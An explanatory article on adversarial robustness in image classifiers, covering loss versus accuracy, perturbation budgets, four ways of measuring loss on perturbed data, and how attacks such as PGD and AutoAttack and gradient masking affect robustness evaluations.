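# Adversarial robustness measured by loss on perturbed data, and how it relates to performance on clean data

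## Loss, test accuracy and adversarial examples

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone slightly alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as cat or truck. To measure robustness, researchers change each picture in an ordinary test in the way that hurts the model's performance most, within a fixed limit on the size of the change, and record the errors. They then compare the result with clean accuracy, the model's score on the unchanged pictures (many papers call this "standard" or "natural" accuracy).

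How performance on adversarially perturbed data relates to performance on clean data has been an open question since early in the research. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote that no one had yet built a model that resisted adversarial perturbations and also kept the best available accuracy on clean inputs. Later work has found robust models that do worse on clean data, a few that do better, and theoretical cases where no model can do well at both.

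### Scores, loss and accuracy

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a picture, and returns one score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. To turn scores into probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. In a three-class example from *Softmax Regression Implementation*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 0.208, 0.689 and 0.103, so the classifier predicts chicken.

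Loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For example, a model might give a picture a probability of 0.689 for "chicken" and 0.103 for "dog". The loss is then −ln 0.689, or about 0.37, if the picture shows a chicken, and −ln 0.103, or about 2.27, if it shows a dog. The loss is zero when the model puts all its probability on the correct class, and it grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero.

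Accuracy is a cruder measure than loss. It is the share of inputs for which the correct class gets the highest score, regardless of how confident the model was. Both measures are calculated from the same scores, but they can move in opposite directions. Dive into Deep Learning notes that a model's loss can rise while its accuracy is still improving if the model grows overconfident on a few mistakes. Suppose one model classifies eight out of ten pictures correctly, giving the correct class a probability of 0.7 on each of those eight and 0.3 on the other two. Its average loss is 0.53. A second model classifies nine correctly, each with a probability of 0.9, but gives the correct class a probability of only 0.0001 on the picture it gets wrong. It is more accurate, but its average loss is 1.02, nearly twice as high. Some papers on robustness report loss and others report accuracy, and an improvement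 in one doesn't guarantee an improvement in the other.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to lower the average loss on a collection of labelled examples called the training set. Because the parameters were chosen to suit those examples, performance on them overstates how well the model does on new ones. Researchers therefore set aside other labelled examples, called the test set, that are not used in training. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* notes that, because the model does not depend on the test examples, its true error can be estimated by averaging its errors on them. With 10,000 test pictures and an accuracy near 83%, the standard error of that average is about 0.4 percentage points.

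The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's performance on training data and on test data. In the textbook's example, a simple linear classifier with 7,850 parameters learned to recognise small pictures of clothing. It reached 84.2% accuracy on its 60,000 training pictures and 82.8% on 10,000 test pictures it had not seen, a gap of 1.4 points. Its average loss was 0.47 on the training pictures and 0.50 on the test pictures. A model with a small gap can still be bad, since a classifier that guesses at random does equally badly on both sets and so has no gap. Researchers can also compute the gap on perturbed inputs, where it may be much larger or smaller than on clean ones.

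### Adversarial examples

Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on fixed data. MIT lecture notes describe an attack as holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the input to raise the loss. If the model now gets the altered input wrong, that input is an adversarial example.

A perturbation set defines the changes an attacker may make to an input. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, explain that researchers typically choose this set so that the correct label stays the same. For example, an image of a panda must still show a panda after every permitted change. Otherwise, a changed prediction might be correct, and the measurement would penalize a model for responding to a real difference.

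The idea is older than modern neural networks. By 2004, researchers knew that spammers could defeat simple filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered the problem in deep networks in 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network assign a wrong label of their choosing. They found a barely visible change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. It works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then moves every value by the same small amount in the direction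 that does. The best-known result, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces, is a picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon.

### How small is small

A change to a picture is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value. Write it as δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ). Researchers measure its size with a norm, and two norms dominate the field:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.
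- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary geometric length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).

The perturbation set then consists of every δ whose norm is at most some budget ε. A budget means little without its norm.

Digital pictures usually store each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers divide these by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, may become anything from 112 to 128. Every value in the picture may move by up to this much at the same time, and in different directions.

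An ℓ2 budget instead limits the overall size of the change. With a budget of 0.5 on a picture with 3,072 values, the attacker can move one value by half its range or move every value by about 2.3 steps. Moving every value by 8 steps produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, which exceeds this budget. Each type of budget therefore allows changes that the other forbids, and a model that withstands one set of changes may fail against the other.

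Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation of why changes of 3% can matter. It starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. With 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, the score rises by about 96m, while changing a single value would raise it by only 0.03m on average. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the score by less than 2m if the weights are of equal size.

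Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same effect to appear. They pointed out that the one-step method, which finds the worst change exactly only for simple linear models, also worked on deep ones. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, a type of network with an error rate of about 1% on clean test digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The budget was large, a quarter of the brightness range, though people can still read digits altered that much because the originals are almost pure black and white. Szegedy and colleagues compared random and directed changes, and found that one of their digit classifiers made no errors under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 but failed on every picture under directed changes that averaged only 0.065.

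Most of the later evidence comes from three larger collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of pictures but 100 classes, so each class has 500 training pictures instead of 5,000. The competition version of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, 50,000 validation photographs, and 100,000 test photographs whose labels the organisers keep hidden (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

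Croce and colleagues set the perturbation limits that most papers now use: 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for the two CIFAR datasets, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. They describe robustness to perturbations within these limits as necessary but not sufficient. A slight rotation or colour shift can far exceed the limits without changing the label, so a high score on the leaderboard doesn't show that a model is robust to either.

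### Three questions about robustness and clean performance

Writers often ask whether robustness and accuracy "conflict" as if that were a single question. It covers at least three:

1. Does training a model for robustness lower its clean accuracy?
2. Among models trained in the ordinary way, do the less sensitive ones generalise better?
3. Could any model do well on both measures?

A model that is both accurate and robust might exist even if no known training method finds it, because there is too little data or the network is too small. Robust training would then reduce accuracy even though the task itself doesn't require that tradeoff. Similarly, ordinary models with lower sensitivity might generalise better, but accuracy might still fall when training pushes sensitivity far below the range seen in those models.

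Robust training involves a trade-off if it lowers clean accuracy when the data, model and computing power are held fixed. In the earliest results, clean accuracy rose instead. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of clean and altered digits, an early form of adversarial training, and its error on clean test digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar benefit when training examples were scarce, but lower clean accuracy with the full datasets. Lower clean accuracy is the usual finding today. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found that the robust models had lower average clean accuracy in all four combinations of dataset and perturbation budget.

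For ordinary models, trained without any robustness method, the question is whether sensitivity to small changes, which differs from model to model, goes along with performance on new data. The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues contains a first hint. They trained six digit classifiers and measured the average size of the change needed to make each one misclassify every training picture. Some of the models had a stronger penalty on large weights (weight decay). The gap in the table is test error minus training error.

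| Model | Training error | Test error | Gap (points) | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, two layers of 100 units | 0% | 1.64% | 1.64 | 0.058 |
| Linear, weak weight decay | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.7 | 0.062 |
| Network, two layers of 200 units | 0% | 1.54% | 1.54 | 0.065 |
| Linear classifier on learned features | 0.57% | 1.9% | 1.33 | 0.086 |
| Linear, stronger weight decay | 10% | 9.4% | −0.6 | 0.10 |
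| Linear, extreme weight decay | 21.2% | 20% | −1.2 | 0.14 |

The least sensitive model, at the bottom, has by far the worst test error. It also has the smallest generalisation gap, because it does even worse on its training data. So whether less sensitive models "generalise better" here depends on whether that means lower test error or a smaller gap. Six models that differ in both design and weight decay are not enough to settle the question, but anyone studying sensitivity and generalisation has to specify which of the two they are predicting.

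Whether any model could do well on both clean and perturbed data depends on the task itself, not the training method. Many researchers have believed that one could, because people recognise objects accurately and are not fooled by tiny pixel changes. Tsipras and colleagues doubt that this settles the question. People score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because models use faint, fragile patterns in the data that human vision ignores. If so, part of a standard model's accuracy comes from patterns that an attacker can overwrite. Tsipras and colleagues also constructed an artificial task with this property, in which no classifier can exceed 99% accuracy on both clean and perturbed inputs at once, however much data it learns from.

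## Four ways to compute loss on perturbed data

A test picture has one clean loss, but it has a different perturbed loss for every change that the perturbation set allows. To report a single number, researchers must decide which changes count. Write f for the model, ℓ for the loss, (x, y) for a test input with its correct label, and Δ for the perturbation set. Each of the four common measures averages one of these quantities over the test inputs:

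- Stored-set loss: ℓ(f(x̃), y), where x̃ is an altered copy of x that someone saved before the test.
- Average loss: E_δ[ℓ(f(x + δ), y)], the mean over random perturbations δ from Δ.
- Quantile loss: the smallest u for which P_δ[ℓ(f(x + δ), y) > u] ≤ ρ. This is the highest loss left after discarding the worst share ρ of random perturbations.
- Worst-case loss: the maximum of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over every δ in Δ. Its average over the test inputs is the adversarial loss.

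*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposed the quantile loss as a middle ground between the average and the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the worst-case loss as one of two common definitions of robustness. The other is the average size of the smallest change that makes the model fail, which doesn't require a perturbation budget.

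The worst-case loss takes the maximum for each input before averaging, so the attacker may choose a different change δ for each input. Some papers write the formula with the maximum outside the average. Taken literally, this describes a much weaker attacker, who must use one δ for the whole test set.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x from two input features, where w = (2, −1), and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The test input x = (1, 0.5) has the correct label y = +1 and a score of 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The margin is the score times the label, also 1.5 here, and is positive whenever the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, is ln(1 + e^−margin), which is 0.201 for this input.

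Now allow each input to change by up to ε = 0.3. The allowed changes form a square around x, and its four corners give these results:

| Change to x | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (+0.3, −0.3) | 2.4 | 0.087 |
| (+0.3, +0.3) | 1.8 | 0.153 |
| None | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| (−0.3, −0.3) | 1.2 | 0.263 |
| (−0.3, +0.3) | 0.6 | 0.437 |

If the four corners are equally likely, the average loss is 0.235, which is only slightly above the clean loss because two of the four changes lower the loss. The worst-case loss is 0.437.

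The quantile loss is 0.263 with ρ = 0.25, which excludes the worst corner, and 0.153 with ρ = 0.5. The second value is lower than the clean loss, so the quantile loss is informative about robustness only when ρ is small. Robey and colleagues report results for ρ between 0.01 and 0.1. Because the quantile is hard to minimise, they train on an upper bound, the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. With ρ = 0.5, this average is the mean of 0.263 and 0.437, or 0.350.

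Both random measures also depend on how the perturbations are sampled. Sampling evenly from the whole square instead of its corners lowers the average loss to 0.213. The worst-case loss stays at 0.437 because it depends only on which perturbations Δ contains.

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the worst case without any search. A change δ adds y(w·δ) to the margin. The most harmful change moves every input by ε against the sign of its weight, so it lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁:

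worst margin = clean margin − ε‖w‖₁

In the example ‖w‖₁ = 3, so the margin falls from 1.5 to 1.5 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.6, as in the table. The loss always rises as the margin falls, so this change also gives the highest loss. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the same result for logistic regression, though their printed formula has the right sign only for y = +1. The logistic regression classifier they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on worst-case perturbed digits at ε = 0.25.

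### Why the average and the worst case move apart

The worst-case loss is less than twice the average loss with two inputs, but it can be more than a hundred times the average with thousands of inputs. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, the score typically shifts by ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The attacker shifts it by ε‖w‖₁, which is √n times as large if all n weights have the same size.

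The next table keeps the clean margin at 1.5, ε at 0.3 and ‖w‖₂ at its value in the example, √5, but spreads the weight evenly over more inputs. A CIFAR image has 3,072 inputs.

| Inputs | Average loss | Quantile loss, ρ = 0.01 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.235 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.235 | 0.75 | 5.2 |
| 3,072 | 0.235 | 0.72 | 35.7 |

The average loss does not change, while the worst-case loss keeps growing. The quantile loss stays near the average even though it leaves out only 1% of perturbations. With 3,072 inputs, about one random perturbation in 80 changes the prediction, and almost none increases the loss nearly as much as an attacker can.

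In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a general version of this result. For a linear classifier with d inputs, a change in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial change before it alters the prediction. The same holds for other classifiers if the boundary between their classes curves only slightly. They also considered an attacker who can choose any change within a random subspace. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest adversarial one, which may still be too small to see.

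Random testing therefore estimates average loss well but worst-case loss badly. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly. The next table shows how much the measures can differ on real images, using the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 models that Robey and colleagues tested with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

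| Training | Clean | Average over random changes | Correct on at least 99% of random changes | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| On the worst random changes | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |

Robey and colleagues' own method, which trains the model on the worst random changes, does best on both random measures and worst under attack. Whether this model is "more robust" than the adversarially trained one therefore depends on the measure.

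### Why a stored set makes models look better

The best-known stored set is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of damage, such as motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severity levels. To score a model on one kind of damage, they add up its error rates at the five levels and divide by the total for AlexNet, an early deep network. The average over the 15 kinds, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7, compared with 100 for AlexNet.

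Everyone who uses ImageNet-C tests on the same pictures, so results are easy to produce and compare. Some of its corruptions, such as fog and blur, also resemble those in ordinary photos. But nobody chose the corruptions to defeat the model being tested, and a fixed test set loses its value once similar pictures enter the training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the corruptions, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models trained on pictures from the web have already been trained on most of them. Scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off, and it is unclear whether newer models handle unfamiliar corruptions better or have just been trained on these ones. Li and colleagues built a replacement from six highly artificial distortions that rarely occur online, but it is also a fixed set, so it could lose its value if similar pictures enter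 the training data.

A stored set can also hold adversarial examples computed against another model. If every stored change lies within the perturbation set, the stored-set loss can never exceed the adversarial loss, because the worst-case measure takes the maximum over all allowed changes, including the stored one. The difference can be very large. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, a training method with a setting, 1/λ, that controls how much weight robustness gets. They tested a CIFAR-10 model trained with 1/λ = 1 on examples from three sources:

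| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 88.64% |
| Adversarial examples made against a standard model | 87.60% |
| Adversarial examples made against another robust model | 70.14% |
| Adversarial examples made against the model itself | 49.14% |

The tests used the same attack method, number of steps (20) and ℓ∞ budget (0.031), and differed only in the model used to guide the attack. Someone who tested only with the examples made against a standard model would conclude that perturbations lower this model's accuracy by about one percentage point, when they can lower it by at least 39.5.

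Transferred examples work best when the two models have similar weaknesses, as *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains. A standard model and a robust one have different weaknesses, so examples made against the standard model are a particularly easy test for the robust one.

Stored examples are still useful as a check on a direct attack. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained digit network with a single gradient step, which gave an error rate of 17.9%. The same network had an error rate of 19.6% on examples made against their original network with an equal perturbation budget. Its true worst-case error was therefore at least 19.6%, and the direct attack had missed some of the failures.

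### Loss, accuracy and unchanged predictions

All four measures work for errors as well as for loss. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, the average loss becomes the probability that the model misclassifies a randomly perturbed input. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) calls 1 minus this probability probabilistic robustness. The worst-case loss becomes robust error, and 1 minus robust error is robust accuracy.

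Adversarial loss can rise sharply while robust accuracy stays the same. In the two-input example, the worst perturbation more than doubles the loss, from 0.201 to 0.437, but the margin stays positive, so the prediction is still correct. The attacker would need ε = 1.5/3 = 0.5 to reach the decision boundary.

Cross-entropy loss on perturbed data puts an upper limit on robust error. A model that predicts the wrong class gives the correct one a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that input is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. Robust error is therefore at most the adversarial loss divided by 0.693. For example, an adversarial loss of 0.07 means a robust error of no more than about 10%. A low robust error does not limit the adversarial loss in the same way, because cross-entropy has no maximum.

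With three or more classes, the perturbation that causes the highest loss may leave the prediction correct even when another perturbation causes an error. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.40 and the other two with 0.30 each, so the prediction is correct with a loss of 0.92. Another gives the correct class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.55, which makes the prediction wrong but lowers the loss to 0.80. An attack that searches only for the highest loss would report the first perturbation and count the input as safe.

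Papers also differ on what counts as a failure. In *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, Liu (2026) separates three definitions, which compare the prediction on the perturbed input with different things:

- the correct label of the original input;
- the model's own prediction on the original input;
- the correct label of the perturbed input, which may have changed.

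Comparing a model's predictions with each other measures stability, not correctness. Hendrycks and Dietterich do this with ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C. It consists of short sequences in which a picture gradually shifts, tilts or brightens, and they count how often the prediction changes from frame to frame. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would get a perfect score. Stability is therefore necessary but not sufficient for classifying an input correctly under every allowed change, since a stable prediction may be wrong throughout.

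The result also depends on which inputs are counted. *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 models by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), measures robustness to random changes only on pictures whose clean versions the model classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained model still classifies 98.0% of these pictures correctly under at least 99% of random changes. For a model trained on pictures with random noise, the figure is 94.9%. From comparisons like this, Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally beats methods designed for random changes.

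But the adversarially trained model classifies only 83.8% of clean pictures correctly, against 94.2% for the model trained on noise. Multiplying each pair of figures gives the share of all test pictures that are both correct and stable, and this reverses the ranking, with 82.2% for adversarial training and 89.4% for noise training. Under a strong attack, the adversarially trained model ranks higher again, with 46.3% against 0%. Leaving out misclassified pictures separates robustness from accuracy, but it also hides any clean accuracy lost in making a model robust.

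### Clean error and boundary error

Robust error has a simple relationship to clean error. A model can get a picture wrong when it is clean, get it right when clean but wrong under some allowed change, or get it right under every allowed change. Leaving the picture alone is one of the allowed changes, so a picture that the model gets wrong when clean also counts towards robust error. Boundary error is the share of pictures that the model gets right when clean but wrong under some change. It follows that:

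robust error = clean error + boundary error

For the TRADES model in the table above, the clean error is 11.36% and the boundary error is 39.50%, which add up to a robust error of 50.86%. Zhang and colleagues trained another model with more weight on robustness (1/λ = 6). Its clean error is 15.08%, its boundary error 28.31% and its robust error 43.39%. Clean error rose by 3.7 points, but boundary error fell by 11.2, so robust error fell by 7.5. The boundary errors were measured with an attack that may miss some failures, so the true values could be higher.

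The identity holds for every classifier, including one with no errors of either kind, so it does not show that a trade-off exists. If pictures of different classes always lie more than 2ε apart, a classifier can have zero clean error and zero boundary error by placing its boundaries midway between them. A trade-off exists only if, among the available models, those with lower boundary error have higher clean error.

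Zhang and colleagues constructed a case where this happens. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into stripes of width ε whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. The most accurate classifier labels every stripe correctly, so it has no clean error. But an attacker can move almost any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, compared with 100% for the most accurate classifier.

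The result depends on judging each prediction by the label of the original input, even though moving an input to the next stripe changes its true class. Under Liu's third definition, which uses the correct label of the perturbed input, the classifier that follows the stripes makes no mistakes, while an attacker can always cause an error from the one that answers "positive". The example shows that clean error can conflict with robust error, as researchers usually define it, when perturbations can change the true class.

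The identity means that robust error can never be lower than clean error, and that a model that loses clean accuracy gains robust accuracy only if its boundary error falls by more than its clean error rises. The drop from clean to robust accuracy equals the boundary error, which makes it a poor measure of robustness by itself. Suppose a model learns to recognise a picture that it used to get wrong, but a small change still fools it. Clean error falls, boundary error rises by the same amount and robust error stays the same. The drop grows even though the model has not become worse on any picture.

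## Estimating worst-case loss with attacks and proofs

The perturbation set is too large to find a large network's worst-case loss by checking every change. An ℓ∞ budget on a CIFAR image defines a box with 2^3,072 corners, and the worst change may not lie at a corner. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, so no efficient general method is known. Exact methods exist but are too slow for large networks.

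Researchers instead use an attack to search for a harmful change. If the attack finds one that causes an error, the model is not robust on that picture. If it finds none, the picture may be safe or the attack may have missed something. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and average loss under attack is a lower bound on adversarial loss. A weak attack overestimates the model's robustness because it misses harmful changes.

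### One step and many steps

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss, ∇ₓℓ. It has one number for each input value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The fast gradient sign method uses it once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(f(x), y))

The sign function turns each number into +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full budget. In a deep network, unlike in a linear model, the best direction can change along the way, and a move that raises the loss at first may lower it later.

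Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓℓ(f(x⁽ᵏ⁾), y)))

Here η is the step size, and the projection P moves the picture back to the nearest allowed one. For an ℓ∞ budget, P clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 3/255, a red value of 120 might go to 123, then 126, then 128, because clipping stops it short of 129. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient instead of its signs, and P shortens any change longer than ε.

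The perturbation PGD finds depends on its step size, number of steps and starting point. Suppose a model has one input, ε is 1, and changing the input by δ gives a margin of 10(δ − 0.4)² − 0.05. The clean margin is 1.55, and the prediction is wrong only if δ is between about 0.33 and 0.47.

| Search | Changes tried | Lowest margin found |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 1 from 0 | 1 | 3.55 |
| Steps of 0.25 from 0 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, … | 0.05 |
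| Steps of 0.25 from 0.1 | 0.35 | −0.025 |
| Steps of 0.25 from 0, halved after reaching 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.375 | −0.044 |

The single step overshoots and makes the prediction more secure. Steps of 0.25 from zero alternate between two points forever, so taking more than two doesn't help. A different starting point or a smaller step finds the error. Researchers therefore often run PGD several times from random starting points within the budget and keep the worst result.

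Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, saw similar behaviour on real models. With a fixed step size, the loss levelled off after a few steps unless the steps were extremely small, and extremely small steps did no better in the end. They concluded that the number of steps is a misleading guide to an attack's strength. The next table shows the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model, the TRADES model with 1/λ = 6, under different attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained the model and ran every attack except AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein ran later.

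| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.92% |
| L-BFGS | 81.58% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 81.24% |
| DeepFool | 61.38% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% |

Running PGD for fifty times as many steps lowered the accuracy by only 0.18 points, while a different kind of attack lowered it by another 3.35 points. The estimated boundary error ranges from 3 to 32 points, even though the model and the perturbation budget are the same.

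### Gradient masking

An attack that follows the gradient fails if the gradient gives it no useful direction. Researchers call this gradient masking. The harmful changes still exist, and a different search can find them.

Large scores alone can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss zero. If a model gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1, the top class has a probability of 0.87. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves each prediction the same, but the top probability then differs from 1 by only about e^−200. A computer rounds that difference to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%. An attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, but a combination of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

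Some defences mask gradients by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. They traced it to three causes and found a way around each:

- **Steps in the calculation.** Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when computing the model's output, but used a smooth ramp in its place when computing the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
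- **Randomness.** One defence resized and padded each picture at random, so the gradient for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. Averaging the gradient over many draws solved the problem. The defence's designers had dismissed an attack over so many random choices as "computationally impossible".
- **Very long calculations.** PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean up each picture before classifying it. Gradients through such a long calculation tend to vanish or explode, and BPDA avoids computing them.

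| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy under attack | Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Image quilting and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |

Six of the seven defences ended with 0% to 9% accuracy, and the seventh, tested on handwritten digits, ended with 55%. The other two papers used forms of adversarial training, and their results held up. One had 15% accuracy, but its designers had claimed only 16%. The other, by Madry, Makelov and colleagues, kept 47%. Adding thermometer encoding to that kind of training made the model less robust, because the only attack used in training was too weak to find the model's real weaknesses.

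Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

- A single step does more damage than many.
- An attack that sees only the model's outputs (a black-box attack) beats one that uses its internal workings (a white-box attack).
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search missed.
- A larger budget does not lead to more errors.

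Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the absence of these signs does not prove that a defence is sound, though many researchers had come to treat it as proof. Some defences that inject random noise mask gradients without showing all the signs.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to give reliable estimates without anyone having to tune it for each model. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

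- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss over 100 steps and adjusts its own step size.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search on a different loss. It tries to push the picture into each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps for each.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also with nine target classes and 100 steps for each.
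- **Square Attack** makes up to 5,000 random trials and uses only the model's output scores, so gradient masking does not affect it.

The two APGD attacks start with a step size of 2ε, which is large enough to cross the whole perturbation set. They adjust the step size at preset checkpoints, the first after 22% of the steps. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found so far has stopped rising, they halve the step size and continue from the point with the highest loss.

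The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by the same positive number, so it still works when scores are large. For a correctly classified picture it equals −(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃), where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores in descending order. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −0.5, and so do scores of 500, 300 and 100. The targeted version has a slightly different denominator but is also unaffected by this scaling.

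AutoAttack counts a model as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail on that image. Two attacks that each succeed on half of the images may together succeed on all of them, so combining results image by image can give a lower accuracy than any single attack. The table shows four CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
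| Level-set training | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

For models trained with ordinary adversarial training, all the attacks except Square Attack give similar results. For the other models, some attacks fail badly, with different ones failing on different models.

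Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 published deterministic models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them, and one 0.03 percentage points higher for the other. The result was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. AutoAttack also gave lower results for all nine randomised models, by more than 10 points for seven of them.

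### What AutoAttack misses

The k-winners-take-all model's reported robust accuracy was 52.4%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, which lowered it to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because this suggests gradient masking.

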